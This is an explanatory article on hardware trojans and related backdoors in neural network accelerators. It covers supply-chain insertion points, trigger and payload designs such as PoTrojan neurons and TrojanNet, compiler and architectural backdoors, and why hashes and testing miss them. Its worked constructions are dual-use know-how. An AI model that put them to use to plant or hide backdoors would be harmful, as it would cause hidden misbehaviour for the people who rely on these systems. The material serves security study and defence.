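# Hardware trojans in neural network accelerators

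## How neural network chips are made and what a hardware trojan is

A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a circuit while the chip is being designed or manufactured. It stays in the chip permanently and usually does nothing until a particular condition occurs. Researchers first studied hardware trojans mainly in general-purpose processors and encryption chips. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) was among the first papers to extend the idea to accelerators, the chips (or parts of chips) that run neural networks quickly and with little energy.

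Many companies now design accelerators. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have their own, that OpenAI expects to have a limited number of systems with its own chip, Jalapeño, in place during 2026, and that Anthropic has confirmed it is looking into doing the same. Few of these companies own a factory, so other firms handle the design before it becomes a chip. The changes those firms could make to the design depend on how the chip carries out a network's arithmetic.

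### What the chip calculates

A neural network is a long calculation that repeats one small step, the neuron. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight fixed during training, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The result is the neuron's activation. One common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. For example, with inputs of 2, 0 and 5, weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.2, and a bias of −0.5, the sum is 1 + 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the neuron outputs 1.5. With a bias of −3, the sum would be −1 and the neuron would output 0.

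Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Clements and Lao write this as Hₗ = fₗ(Wₗ · Hₗ₋₁), where Hₗ₋₁ is the list of activations from the previous layer, Wₗ is the table of weights and biases, and fₗ is the activation function. In a classifier, the last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. If a traffic-sign classifier gives "stop" a logit of 8 and "right of way" a logit of 3, with all other classes lower, it predicts "stop". To change the prediction to "right of way", an attacker only needs to make its logit the highest.

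The step is simple, but a network repeats it many times. VGG-16, an older image classifier, has 138 million weights and biases and needs about 15.5 billion multiply-and-add operations per image, according to *A Parameterizable Convolution Accelerator for Embedded Deep Learning Applications* (Mousouliotis and Keramidas, 2026). To save memory and use smaller multipliers, engineers quantise the model, which means they store weights and activations as low-precision numbers, often 8-bit integers from −128 to 127. Mousouliotis and Keramidas use 8 bits for both weights and activations.

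### Two kinds of accelerator

*Toolflows for Mapping Convolutional Neural Networks on FPGAs* (Venieris, Kouris and Bouganis, 2018) divides accelerators into streaming architectures and single computation engines. A streaming architecture gives each layer of the network its own block of hardware and chains the blocks together, so data flows through the chip in the same order as through the model. Engineers have to generate a new circuit for each new network.

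Some streaming designs build the weights into the circuit. Haddoc2, a tool that Venieris and colleagues describe, treats every weight as a constant, so a multiplication by 0 disappears from the circuit, a multiplication by 1 becomes a plain wire, and a multiplication by a power of two becomes a bit shift. One can then identify which of the model's weights a group of gates implements. In an image network, however, gates match neurons only loosely, because one group of gates applies the same small set of weights to each position in the picture in turn.

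For years, fixed weights suited only small networks, but the start-up Taalas has now built a chip, HC1, with the language model Llama 3.1 8B hard-wired into it. Its chief executive, Bajic, announced the chip in *The path to ubiquitous AI*. AMD agreed to buy the company in August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that a finished Taalas chip runs only the model it was built for, and that chips for different models differ in only two of their more than 100 physical layers.

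The single computation engine is the more flexible design. Software runs the network's layers one after another through a single array of arithmetic units. For each layer, the engine loads the inputs and weights from memory, in pieces if they do not fit, then computes and stores the result. One example is the DPU, a commercial accelerator from the chip company Xilinx. Its largest version performs up to 4,096 operations per clock cycle, so a network the size of VGG-16 would occupy the same units for millions of cycles.

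In such an engine, no circuit is dedicated to a particular neuron in the model. A multiplier works for one neuron now and for another a few nanoseconds later, and next week it may run a different network. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) note in *Evil from Within* that the accelerator receives excerpts of the weights with no indication of which model or layer they belong to, and that the model often does not yet exist when the chip is built. A trojan meant for one particular neuron would therefore have to detect when the hardware was processing that neuron.

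### From specification to finished chip

OpenAI developed its Jalapeño chip with Broadcom, and TSMC manufactures it, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. This division of labour is ordinary. OpenAI says the chip took nine months to go from first design to tape-out, when the finished layout goes to the factory. The usual time is one and a half to two years, according to Tom's Hardware, which credits part of the speed to Broadcom's reuse of its own logic across different customers' chips. These accounts show that a new chip can include substantial older work by another firm, but none of them reports any tampering.

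A chip design begins as a specification of what the chip must do. Engineers turn it into register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes how data move between the chip's small storage cells, called registers, from one clock tick to the next. Signals still have readable names at this stage, so a dishonest employee can see what each part is for, and a malicious addition looks like ordinary code.

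Few companies write all the RTL for a large chip themselves. Designers buy IP cores, which are ready-made circuits from other companies, and an accelerator may itself be such a core inside a car's or phone's main chip. The buyer may know very little about a core that its vendor knows completely. Xilinx, for example, distributes the DPU's code in encrypted form. A trojan could also be inserted at the integrator, the firm that joins the cores together. *CITADEL* (2026), a study of trojans inserted at this stage, assumes that the RTL designer and the factory are honest but the integrator is not. The integrator can alter the RTL but never touches the physical design.

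Synthesis software then converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of gates and the wires between them. The software merges, moves and shares logic to save space, so the same RTL trojan can produce many different arrangements of gates (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026, *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans*). An inspector who receives only the netlist lacks most of the clues that the code contained. *Ten years of hardware Trojans*, a survey from the attacker's side, lists the design software as a possible point of attack, along with in-house teams, IP vendors, factories and distributors.

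The next step is the layout, a geometric drawing of every transistor and wire. The design house sends it, usually as a GDSII file, to a foundry, the factory that makes masks from it and prints the circuit on silicon wafers. Foundry staff see shapes instead of named functions, although specialists can reconstruct a netlist from the shapes. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) assume that the design is clean when it leaves the design house and that the attack happens afterwards. A wholly malicious foundry could do almost anything, so they consider a weaker attacker who swaps one standard building block for another from the same library. A single foundry employee or someone who intercepts the file transfer could do this, and everyone else at the foundry would then manufacture the altered design in good faith.

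Finally, testers feed the finished chip known inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. They are looking for manufacturing faults, and they see only the behaviour that their inputs trigger.

This chain applies to an ASIC, a chip whose circuit is fixed at manufacture. An FPGA leaves the factory as a grid of configurable logic, and its owner later loads a circuit onto it from a file. The owner can replace a tampered file, but removing a trojan from an ASIC means replacing the chip. Researchers like FPGAs because they can build and alter a circuit without paying a foundry. Warnecke and colleagues argue that their FPGA trojan closely approximates the same trojan in an ASIC. That is plausible for the logic, but researchers cannot use an FPGA to measure how much area or power the trojan would need in an ASIC.

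How much each of these people learns about the neural network depends on the arrangement. The maker of a general engine learns nothing about it from the chip design, because someone else supplies the weights years later. If the weights are hard-wired, the supply chain gets the whole model but not the data that trained it, as Clements and Lao noted in 2018. In a third arrangement, described in *HAMLOCK* (2025), a customer sends a trained model to an outside hardware maker to be put on an FPGA or ASIC, so one untrusted firm has both the model and the circuit. Much of the disagreement over how realistic these attacks are arises because studies assume different arrangements.

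### Trigger and payload

A trojan generally has a trigger, which is the condition that switches it on, and a payload, which is what it does then. Nader Tehrani and colleagues give a small example unrelated to neural networks. The trojan monitors a stream of bytes, stores the previous one, and forces the circuit to reset when the byte AA (10101010 in binary) is followed directly by 55 (01010101). The trigger is the comparison with AA and 55, and the payload is the reset.

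Whether testing would catch this depends partly on the length of the byte sequence that triggers the reset. In random data, a given pair of neighbouring bytes matches a two-byte sequence with a probability of 1 in 65,536, so a tester who sent a million random bytes would expect about fifteen resets. Each further byte in the sequence divides the probability by 256. With eight bytes it falls to roughly 1 in 18 billion billion, and no practical test would trigger the reset by chance.

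Triggers and payloads are more varied in accelerators. The survey *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) describes triggers that respond to a rare data value or input image, to a sequence of such inputs, or to repeated use of one memory address. A few trojans are always on and escape notice because their payload affects only certain images. Payloads can leak information, change weights or results, or drain a device's battery.

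### Overhead, variation and the golden reference

A trojan's extra circuitry takes up room, draws power and may slow the chip down. Researchers report this overhead as a percentage of the host circuit. The trojan that Warnecke and colleagues put into the DPU enlarged the circuit by 0.24% and added no running time. The same trojan would be a smaller percentage of a bigger chip, so figures from different studies are hard to compare.

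A small overhead is hard to measure because manufacturing leaves slight differences in transistors and wires, so even two trojan-free copies of one design differ in power use and speed. Lee and colleagues cite work on encryption chips in which power traces varied much more between devices than between different secret keys on one device. A trojan that adds a fraction of a per cent to the power draw can be impossible to distinguish from that variation.

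Many inspection methods start from a golden reference, a design or chip that the inspector knows to be clean. Nader Tehrani and colleagues call a golden chip "often difficult and expensive to obtain" for modern designs. If the attacker works at the foundry, the design house can still compare images of the finished chip with its own layout. But high-resolution imaging usually destroys the sample, so inspectors can check only a few chips from a batch. Warnecke and colleagues argue that no clean version exists if the attacker is the designer or the IP vendor, because the trojan was in the original.

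### Other attacks on the same hardware

Lee and colleagues sort the threats to accelerators by how much of the hardware the owner can trust. In the mildest case, the chip is safe and the attacker can reach only the parts around it, such as the separate memory that holds the weights. In one method, Rowhammer, the attacker repeatedly reads the rows of memory cells on either side of a target row until a bit in the target row flips. One group flipped about 20 bits this way in at most 100 seconds, and other work found that 10 to 20 well-chosen flips can reduce a network's accuracy to that of random guessing.

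A stronger attacker can access the chip while it is running. In a side-channel attack, the attacker measures the chip's power use or electromagnetic radiation to infer details of the computation, such as how many layers the model has. In a fault attack, the attacker disturbs the chip so that it miscalculates. In one experiment, glitches in 0.1% of clock cycles significantly lowered a network's accuracy, even though the attacker did not know the model.

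Both cases assume that the manufacturer built the chip as designed. A trojan violates that assumption. The attacker must get access to the design before the chip is made, and may later need only to present the right input. Fault research has found that neural networks tolerate small random errors, so an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer must choose carefully what to disturb, and this applies to trojans as well.

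### The weight backdoor

An attacker can make a model give a particular wrong answer without changing the circuit, by putting a backdoor in the model's weights. A weight backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a trigger. Some authors call it a neural trojan, which is easy to confuse with a hardware trojan. The oldest way to create one is to add doctored examples to the training data.

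Warnecke and colleagues added a backdoor to a trained classifier of German traffic signs without access to its training data. They photographed 30 stop signs and made a copy of each picture with a small square pattern added to the sign. Then they adjusted the weights of the last layer until the model classified the signs with the pattern as "right of way" and still classified the plain signs as "stop".

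Researchers measure such an attack by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's answer, and by clean accuracy, the accuracy on ordinary inputs. With a pattern covering 6.25% of the picture, changing seven weights was enough to reach a success rate of 90% without lowering accuracy on the ordinary test images. A driver or a test engineer would notice nothing until a sign with the pattern appeared. But the seven changed weights are in the model file, and anyone with a trusted copy of the original can find them by comparing the two.

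## How tampering with the circuit differs from tampering with the weights

Comparing a model file with a trusted copy exposes a backdoor in the weights but not a trojan that exists only in the circuit, because such a trojan leaves the file unchanged. Clements and Lao write the output of a whole network as F(x, W), where x is the input, W is all the weights, and F is the calculation the designers intended. Let G be the calculation the chip actually performs. On a chip without a trojan, G(x, W) equals F(x, W) for every input, apart from rounding. On a chip with a trojan that a trigger activates, the two are equal for almost every input and differ when the trigger is present.

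### What a matching hash proves

Engineers usually check a model file by computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file. If the delivered file's hash matches the published one, the owner can be practically certain of having the right W. But the match doesn't show whether the chip will compute F or G, because both take the same W.

A neuron with weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.2 and a bias of −0.5 should output 4 for inputs of 7, 0 and 5. A tampered chip could compute this neuron correctly except when the first input is exactly 7, and then output 100. It holds the same weights as an untampered chip, so a hash of the weights matches on both.

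Warnecke and colleagues' trojan swaps a few weights as they enter the accelerator. If δ is the change to those weights, then G(x, W) = F(x, W + δ) for the target model, and G equals F for every other model. The owner's file is clean, but the model behaves as if the file had been tampered with. A cryptographic signature on the file does not help. Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) point out in *ImpNet* that a signature shows that a model came from someone with the right key, but the user still has to trust that person's whole supply chain.

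The owner could instead run the chip and compare its answers with those of a trusted computer. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) defines several kinds of equivalence for compilers, the programs that translate a model into machine code, and the definitions apply equally well to chips. Two versions of a model are semantically equivalent if their outputs are the same for every possible input, decision-equivalent if the predicted class is the same for every possible input, and observably decision-equivalent if the predicted class is the same for every input tested. Testing can establish only the last kind, so an attacker chooses a trigger that nobody is likely to test.

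Untampered chips of different types can also give slightly different answers to the same calculation. Computers round the results of floating-point additions, so the order of the additions can affect the last digits. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) reports a calculation whose true answer is 1, for which an Nvidia A100 GPU returned 0.99999994 and an Nvidia H100 returned 0.99999905. An inspector who compares a suspect chip with a trusted one of another type therefore has to tolerate small differences. Integer arithmetic, common in accelerators for quantised models, largely avoids the problem.

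Rounding differences between GPUs rarely change a prediction by accident, but an attacker can choose weights that make them do so. Möller and colleagues adjusted image classifiers until a chosen picture lay almost exactly on the border between two classes, so that rounding placed it in one class on one GPU and in the other class on another. In the standard 32-bit format, this worked in at least 94% of attempts for every pair of GPUs that did not compute identically. None of the GPUs had been tampered with, so when two chips classify a picture differently, the cause may be the weights.

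### Four places to hide the behaviour

An attacker can put hidden behaviour in the weights, in the structure of the network (its layers and the connections between them), in the compiler, or in the circuit.

| Place | What the attacker needs | What the model file reveals | Effect of retraining | Repair | Possible triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Access to the weights or training data | Changed weights, given a trusted copy | Fine-tuning may weaken the backdoor; training from scratch removes it | Replace the file | Patterns in the input |
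| Structure | Control over the model's code or layout | An unexpected connection or branch | None | Restore the clean structure and retrain if necessary | Patterns in the input |
| Compiler | Control over the compiler or the compiled program | Nothing | None, if the owner uses the same compiler again | Recompile with a clean compiler | Patterns in the input; in principle, counts and time |
| Circuit | Access to design or manufacture, and usually knowledge of the model | Nothing, unless the attack also changes weights | The circuit stays; its effect may disappear | Replace the ASIC or reload the FPGA | Patterns in the input, values inside the network, counts and time |

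Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, compared backdoors in a network's weights with one in its architecture. They put backdoors into an image classifier in three ways: by altering the training data, by editing the weights, and by adding a connection from the input image to a late layer. The added connection normally carries a zero, but when the image contains a small checkerboard pattern, the connection adds large numbers that swamp the later layers. The researchers then wiped all the weights and retrained each network on photographs of faces. The checkerboard no longer had any special effect on the two networks with weight backdoors, but it still reduced the accuracy of the third to chance.

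The attacker gives up control over which wrong answer the network produces, because nobody can predict which class the large numbers will lead to without knowing the future weights. The extra connection is also visible to anyone who examines the network's structure, though reading the source code may not be enough to find it. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports disclosures of models on public hubs that had acquired hidden branches during conversion to a standard file format.

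A compiler backdoor is the attack most similar to a hardware trojan, because it also changes the calculation without altering the training data, weights or published structure. Clifford and colleagues modified TVM, a widely used compiler, so that it added a trigger detector and a switch to the model it was compiling. The attack succeeded on every triggered input and did not affect clean ones. Their image trigger is a faint patch of 10 by 10 pixels in three colour channels. Each of the 300 values either matches a reference value or does not, so there are 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns and no tester will find the right one by guessing.

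The compiled program contains evidence of the tampering. When Clifford and colleagues converted an infected language model back into readable code, they found about 600 extra lines in a function of 12,000. They still consider detection infeasible in general unless the inspector knows the exact attack. But an owner who distrusts a compiler can use another one the same day and compare the results, which is far faster and cheaper than getting a second chip from an independent supply chain.

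An unmodified compiler can activate a backdoor hidden in a model's weights. Chen and colleagues prepared models whose triggers had no effect until an official compiler reordered the arithmetic. Four backdoor detectors did not flag the models before compilation, and the attack succeeded every time afterward. Because the backdoor was in the weights but worked only after compilation, inspectors should test the compiled model on the hardware that will run it.

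### What retraining does to a trojan

Retraining cannot remove a malicious circuit, but it can keep the circuit from activating. The trojan of Warnecke and colleagues acts only if the incoming weights match the model that the attacker prepared for, so a software update that changes those weights would leave it dormant. The backdoor itself, however, still had a high success rate after they fine-tuned three models for 20 passes through 4,400 images. They conclude that a trojan could act on an approximate match.

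*HAMLOCK* describes a trojan that requires changes to both the weights and the circuit. The attacker changes a few neurons so that they produce unusually high activations when the image contains the trigger, and the circuit responds to those activations. The changed weights alone do not cause a wrong answer, so a backdoor scanner that looks for wrong answers does not detect them. Comparing the weights with a trusted copy would reveal the changes, but the owner would first have to extract the weights from the finished device, which the paper describes as practically impossible. In one of the paper's two scenarios, the customer trains a clean model and the hardware maker alters it after delivery, so checking the hash of the customer's own file would not reveal the change.

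If the payload does not depend on particular weights, installing a new model does not stop the trojan. A software patch cannot remove the circuit either. At best, the owner can keep the triggering inputs from reaching the chip, which requires knowing what they are.

### Triggers that depend on time

An ordinary image classifier has no memory from one picture to the next, so a backdoor in its weights can respond only to what is in the current picture. A circuit can also contain a counter or a clock. Its output is then G(x, W, s), where x is the picture, W is the weights, and s is the chip's internal state, such as the number of images processed so far. A 32-bit counter that goes up by one for each image takes about four and a half years to fill at 30 images a second.

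A chip with a hardware trojan may pass every test in its first week and behave differently in its third year, and testing it on a larger set of pictures cannot fix this. A trojan that is active only briefly also hampers an investigation after an accident, because the investigator can feed the same picture to the same chip and get the right answer. *HAMLOCK* argues that such a failure would look like a random glitch.

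Compiled code is an ordinary program, so it too could in principle count runs or read a clock. The ability to keep time therefore distinguishes both circuits and compiled code from weights. Clifford and colleagues designed a backdoor based on the relative speed of two parallel processes, but they could not get it to work in TVM.

### The production phase

Researchers in 2018 sorted attacks on neural networks by when the attack happens, what it aims to achieve, whether it seeks one particular wrong answer or any wrong answer, and how much the attacker knows. In their scheme, an attack happens either in the training phase, where it interferes with how the model learns, or in the application phase, where it exploits a finished model already in use.

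Clements and Lao added a production phase, in which a company turns a trained model into hardware. They classified their trojan as a production-phase attack on the model's reliability that could be designed to cause either a particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. They called the attacker's knowledge "greybox", or partial, because it does not include the training or test data.

Adding a production phase corrected an omission, since neither of the older phases covered a dishonest factory. But it treats production as a step that follows training. That order holds for a chip with hard-wired weights, but a general-purpose accelerator is usually built before the model is trained. The trojan of Warnecke and colleagues does not fit into a single phase, because the attacker inserts the circuit during production and supplies the malicious weights after deployment.

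Clifford and colleagues later published a more detailed breakdown, listing 24 points where an attacker could insert a backdoor and 24 where a defender could look for one. Both lists include hardware as a separate entry. They argue that a defender can reliably detect some backdoors only at the stage where the attacker inserted them. For a hardware trojan, that means examining the chip or its design.

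### Faults induced while the chip is running

Clements and Lao left fault injection in the application phase, and the notation shows why. A Rowhammer attack flips bits in the memory that holds the weights. The chip then correctly computes F(x, W′), where W′ is the damaged copy. The file on disk still has the right hash, but a hash of the weights in memory would be wrong, and reloading the file would repair the damage. With a trojan, both hashes can be right, and reloading the file does not remove the trojan.

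An attacker who tampers with the weights also needs a different kind of access. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card, an Nvidia A6000. It assumed that the attacker could run programs on the same card as the victim and that the card's error correction was off. The attack produced eight bit flips, and a single well-placed flip lowered the accuracy of each of five image classifiers by 56% to 80%.

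A single bit flip can have a large effect because of the number format. In a 16-bit floating-point weight, changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so flipping its top bit shifts it by only 128 steps. Warnecke and colleagues cite work in which attackers needed several flips to damage a quantised network, and other work in which a single flip could take days to carry out.

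Nvidia recommended switching on error correction to defend against Rowhammer. In 2026 a Toronto team that included all three *GPUHammer* researchers broke that defence with an attack called GPUThor. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* lists the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 workstation cards as affected. The researchers found no bit flips on cards with two other kinds of memory, HBM and GDDR7, according to TNW's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

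Rowhammer has been shown to work on real, untampered products, whereas a hardware trojan requires an accomplice in the supply chain. But a trojan can put the chip's owner at risk even if they don't share the chip with strangers, and its payload can work the same way each time instead of depending on which memory cells happen to be weak.

### The problem of the unknown model

The argument so far assumes that the attacker knows W. This is doubtful for general engines, among which Warnecke and colleagues count Google's TPU and Apple's Neural Engine. To change "stop" to "right of way", an attacker must know which weights or activations to change and which of the chip's outputs will represent "right of way". These facts may not exist yet when the chip is designed.

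The objection does not apply to some accelerators, such as chips with hard-wired weights. Bajic says that Taalas can turn a previously unseen model into silicon in two months, so the model exists before the chip does. CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) reports that Taalas had its test chip made in a TSMC process, which means that an outside foundry handles a layout containing the weights. In this case the model, Llama 3.1 8B, was already public. The attacker's knowledge is still incomplete, because the chip accepts low-rank adapters, small sets of weights that customers can add later to fine-tune the model.

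It also does not apply to streaming designs generated for one particular network, or to the arrangement in *HAMLOCK*, where the customer hands a finished model to the hardware maker. *HAMLOCK* focuses on small devices with specialised chips and declares commercial GPUs and CPUs out of scope, so its results do not carry over directly to the data-centre GPUs that run most large models.

An attacker who wants a general-purpose accelerator to give a chosen wrong answer has to supply the chip with information about the model later. Warnecke and colleagues do this with a trojan that the attacker programs after deployment. This requires a second break-in, in which someone extracts the model from a device in use and then loads the malicious weights into the accelerator, for instance in a car workshop or through a remote update. They concede that this takes considerable capabilities and argue that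 states and multinational corporations have them.

*HAMLOCK* proposes that the hardware vendor use its own compiler to send the altered neurons to the chip's tampered units, and says this takes minimal effort. This is plausible for a vendor that supplies both chip and compiler, but it makes the compiler part of the attack, and Clifford and colleagues had already shown that a malicious compiler can attack a model without tampered hardware. The trojan's advantage here is that the compiled program need not contain the code that forces the wrong answer.

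An attacker could also design the trojan for a widely used model and hope that the accelerator will run it. One of the models that Chen and colleagues examined had more than 220 million downloads. This approach is more likely to work on a cheap device that runs the same classifier for years than in a data centre that changes models every few months. The attacker also has to hope that owners do not retrain the model for their own purposes.

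The objection applies much less to sabotage. A trojan that corrupts sums at random, or after a set number of runs, can damage almost any network without information about its weights or classes. But it cannot control which wrong answer the network gives, and the more answers it spoils, the sooner the owner will suspect the chip.

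## Paper constructions: adding neurons and connections to a trained network

Before a chip is made, an attacker who knows the trained model can choose a specific wrong answer for the chip to give. In *PoTrojan*, Zou, Shi and colleagues (2018) used equations and software models to show how to do this by adding a few neurons to a trained network without changing its existing weights. They did not build a circuit.

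In this scenario, a company buys a trained network because it lacks the data or money to train one. To protect the design, the seller delivers the network as a compiled program or an ASIC, so the buyer cannot look inside. A dishonest designer adds the neurons once the trained network meets the buyer's specification. The attacker could also start from a public model, with access to its weights but not its training data.

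In a compiled program, the added neurons are a backdoor in the network's structure, and they become a hardware trojan only if someone builds them as gates. The hard-wired Llama chip from Taalas is the kind of product that Zou and colleagues had in mind. Customers use it through a chatbot and an online service, according to Bajic, so they have even less chance to inspect the circuit than a buyer who has the chip.

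### The four-bit example

Zou and colleagues first trained a tiny network to convert four-bit binary numbers into decimal ones. It has four inputs, five hidden neurons and one output. For the input 1111 it gives 14.922, close to the correct answer of 15.

They then added a neuron, T. Its incoming connections, which they call trigger synapses, come from the four inputs and all have a weight of 1, so T's sum is the number of ones in the input. T outputs 1 if the sum is 4 and 0 otherwise. Its outgoing connection, the payload synapse, leads to the output neuron and has a weight of −1.

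With 1111 as the input, T outputs 1 and the result falls by 1 to 13.922, which rounds to 14. With 0111, the sum is 3 and T outputs 0, so the payload synapse adds 0 and the network still gives 7.094. The other 14 results do not change either. In a second version, the network has a separate output for each of the 16 numbers, and T is strongly connected to the output for 0, so the network labels 1111 as 0.

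Zou and colleagues emphasise that T stays inactive for 15 of the 16 inputs, but this would not hide it, since anyone can test all 16. Using 1111 as the trigger also makes the example look more selective than it is, because no other input contains four ones. If T fired at a sum of 2, it would respond to six inputs: 0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010 and 1100.

### The general trigger and payload

For a larger network, the attacker chooses a trigger picture, runs it through the network, and records the activations aᵢ in the layer before T. The threshold is the weighted sum of these activations, θ = Σ aᵢwᵢ, where wᵢ are the weights of the trigger synapses. When a later picture produces activations Aᵢ, T outputs 1 if Σ Aᵢwᵢ = θ and 0 otherwise.

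Ordinary activation functions do not single out one exact value, so Zou and colleagues also designed a version with three neurons that use step functions. A step function outputs 1 once its input reaches a threshold. The first neuron fires if the sum is at least θ. The second has the same weights with their signs reversed and fires if the sum is at most θ + σ, where σ is a very small number. The third fires only if both of the others do, so the trojan responds when

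θ ≤ Σ Aᵢwᵢ ≤ θ + σ.

With θ = 4 and σ = 0.0001, a sum of 5 activates the first neuron but not the second, and a sum of 3 does the reverse. Only a sum between 4 and 4.0001 activates both.

The payload synapses connect T to the neurons of the next layer, and the attacker can find their weights by subtraction. Suppose three neurons in that layer have sums of 2, −1 and 3 for the trigger picture, and 5, 0 and 1 for a picture of an accordion. The payload weights are the differences, 3, 1 and −2. In a network whose layers form a single chain, every later layer then computes exactly what it would for the accordion. An attacker without a picture of an accordion can search for sums that make the network choose "accordion" with high confidence.

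### Tests on AlexNet and VGG-16

Zou and colleagues tested the design on AlexNet and VGG-16, two classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They chose five photographs to set off the trojans and tried both types of trigger at every layer (8 in AlexNet and 16 in VGG-16), which made 240 trojans in total. Each trojan fired on its own photograph and on none of 1,000 others.

A thousand photographs are a small sample for testing whether a trojan would stay hidden for years. A trojan that fires on none of them could still fire accidentally on up to about 0.3% of images, which at 30 images a second would be once every 11 seconds. None of the 240 trojans fired on the photographs, which suggests that the usual rate is much lower, though they were all tested on the same ones.

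The payloads worked less consistently. When the researchers calculated the weights from one example picture of the target class, the network's average confidence in the target ranged from 0.20 to more than 0.99. The low values came from the example pictures, because the network was equally unsure when it was shown those pictures. When the researchers instead searched for suitable sums, which an attacker can do without example pictures, confidence was at least 0.91 in every case because the search aimed for 0.99.

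The tests also departed from the simple design. In these networks, what the software treats as one neuron produces a grid of values, so the trojan's thresholds became grids too. Zou and colleagues write that this does not affect the triggering mechanism, but it matters for a circuit, because a layer with 224 by 224 positions would need 50,176 thresholds if each position had its own. The name "single-neuron" would then be misleading.

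### What the construction proves

The central claim, that the network's accuracy cannot change unless T fires, follows from arithmetic alone. While T outputs 0, each payload synapse adds 0 times its weight, so the later layers receive the same sums as before. This holds for any network, whereas retraining a network to add a backdoor alters weights that ordinary inputs also use.

But a much simpler program could do the same thing by storing the trigger picture, comparing every input with it, and returning a fixed label when they match. Building the comparison out of neurons makes it resemble the rest of the network, which may help to hide it. The experiments by Zou and colleagues are good evidence that the calculation works as designed, but they did not test whether an inspector would notice the extra neurons, or measure area, power or delay, so they don't show how well the calculation would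 be hidden in a chip.

### Noise and rounding

Zou and colleagues tested with σ set to 0.0001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening a single pixel by one of its 255 steps raises the sum of the pixels by about 0.004, roughly forty times the width of that window. They mention the danger of a face-recognition gate admitting the wrong person, but a camera at a gate never takes exactly the same picture twice. The attacker would have to feed the original file into the system, which requires a level of access that might make the trojan unnecessary.

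Even with the original file, a trigger prepared on one processor could fail on another, because different processors can round the same sum differently. For sums above 2,048, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are at least 0.00024 apart, so the window contains only one number, θ itself.

This is no obstacle on a chip that uses integer arithmetic, but the attacker must calculate θ from the quantised model, because rounding the weights changes the activations. The change can be large when the weights are stored in few bits. Bajic says that the Taalas chip uses a mixture of 3 and 6 bits, which reduces the model's quality somewhat.

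Quantisation also makes the trigger less exact. In the usual method, which Warnecke and colleagues describe, b bits divide the range of values into 2ᵇ − 1 equal steps. If activations run from 0 to 6 and the chip uses 8 bits, one step is 6/255, or about 0.024, and rounding often removes smaller disturbances. Larger ones can cancel out when the trojan adds up many activations. For example, if it sums 1,000 activations with equal weights, and each has a 1% chance of moving one step, with up and down equally likely, the sum stays the same about 13% of the time. A change in the lighting would be more likely to alter the sum, because it tends to move many activations in the same direction.

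However, unrelated pictures also match more often. If the sums of ordinary pictures were spread evenly over 10,000 whole numbers, one picture in 10,000 would activate the trojan by accident, or about one every five and a half minutes at 30 images a second. Widening the window has the same drawback. *LoneNeuron* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar trade-off for a trigger that divides the sum of all pixels by N and checks the remainder. If N is small, too many ordinary pictures match, but if N is large, the attacker may have to alter a picture visibly to get the right remainder.

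### From one picture to many

Zou and colleagues say the main shortcoming of their design is that it needs specific inputs. An attacker would usually prefer a mark that works on any picture, such as a sticker on a road sign. A neuron that sums the whole layer responds to every input with the right sum, but a sticker cannot reliably produce that sum because the rest of the picture also contributes to it.

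Tang, Du and colleagues (2020) solved this problem in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* by giving the added network only a small part of the image. This small, separate network, called TrojanNet, receives a patch of 4 by 4 pixels at a fixed position. Each trigger is a pattern of 5 black and 11 white pixels, which allows 4,368 patterns. TrojanNet has 32 neurons in four layers, plus one output neuron for each trigger in use.

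Tang and colleagues trained TrojanNet without the host network or its training data. It learned to recognise the patterns and to output zeros for everything else, including random patches from photographs. A final step combines the two networks' outputs, weighting TrojanNet's by 0.7 and the host's by 0.3. If TrojanNet gives "right of way" a score of 1 and the host gives "stop" a score of 1, the combined scores are 0.7 and 0.3, and "right of way" wins. If TrojanNet outputs only zeros, the host's scores all shrink by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

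The researchers added TrojanNet to classifiers for traffic signs, two collections of faces, and ImageNet. Every class had its own trigger, up to 1,283 in one of the face classifiers, and the attack success rate was 100% for all four classifiers. The paper's text reports no loss of accuracy, but its results table lists a loss of 0.1 percentage points for two of the four. The more common method, retraining on doctored images, was less effective with several triggers. On traffic signs, its success rate fell from 97.4% with one target class to 52.3% with eight.

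TrojanNet is a more practical attack than PoTrojan because the same small pattern works on any picture, but the pattern still has to appear in almost exactly the right place. Tang and colleagues enlarged the area where it works by adding another network that finds the pattern and passes it on, which makes the addition bigger. The pattern is also fairly conspicuous. When Liu and colleagues showed students pairs of pictures, the students judged 67% of the pictures with a TrojanNet trigger to be different from the originals.

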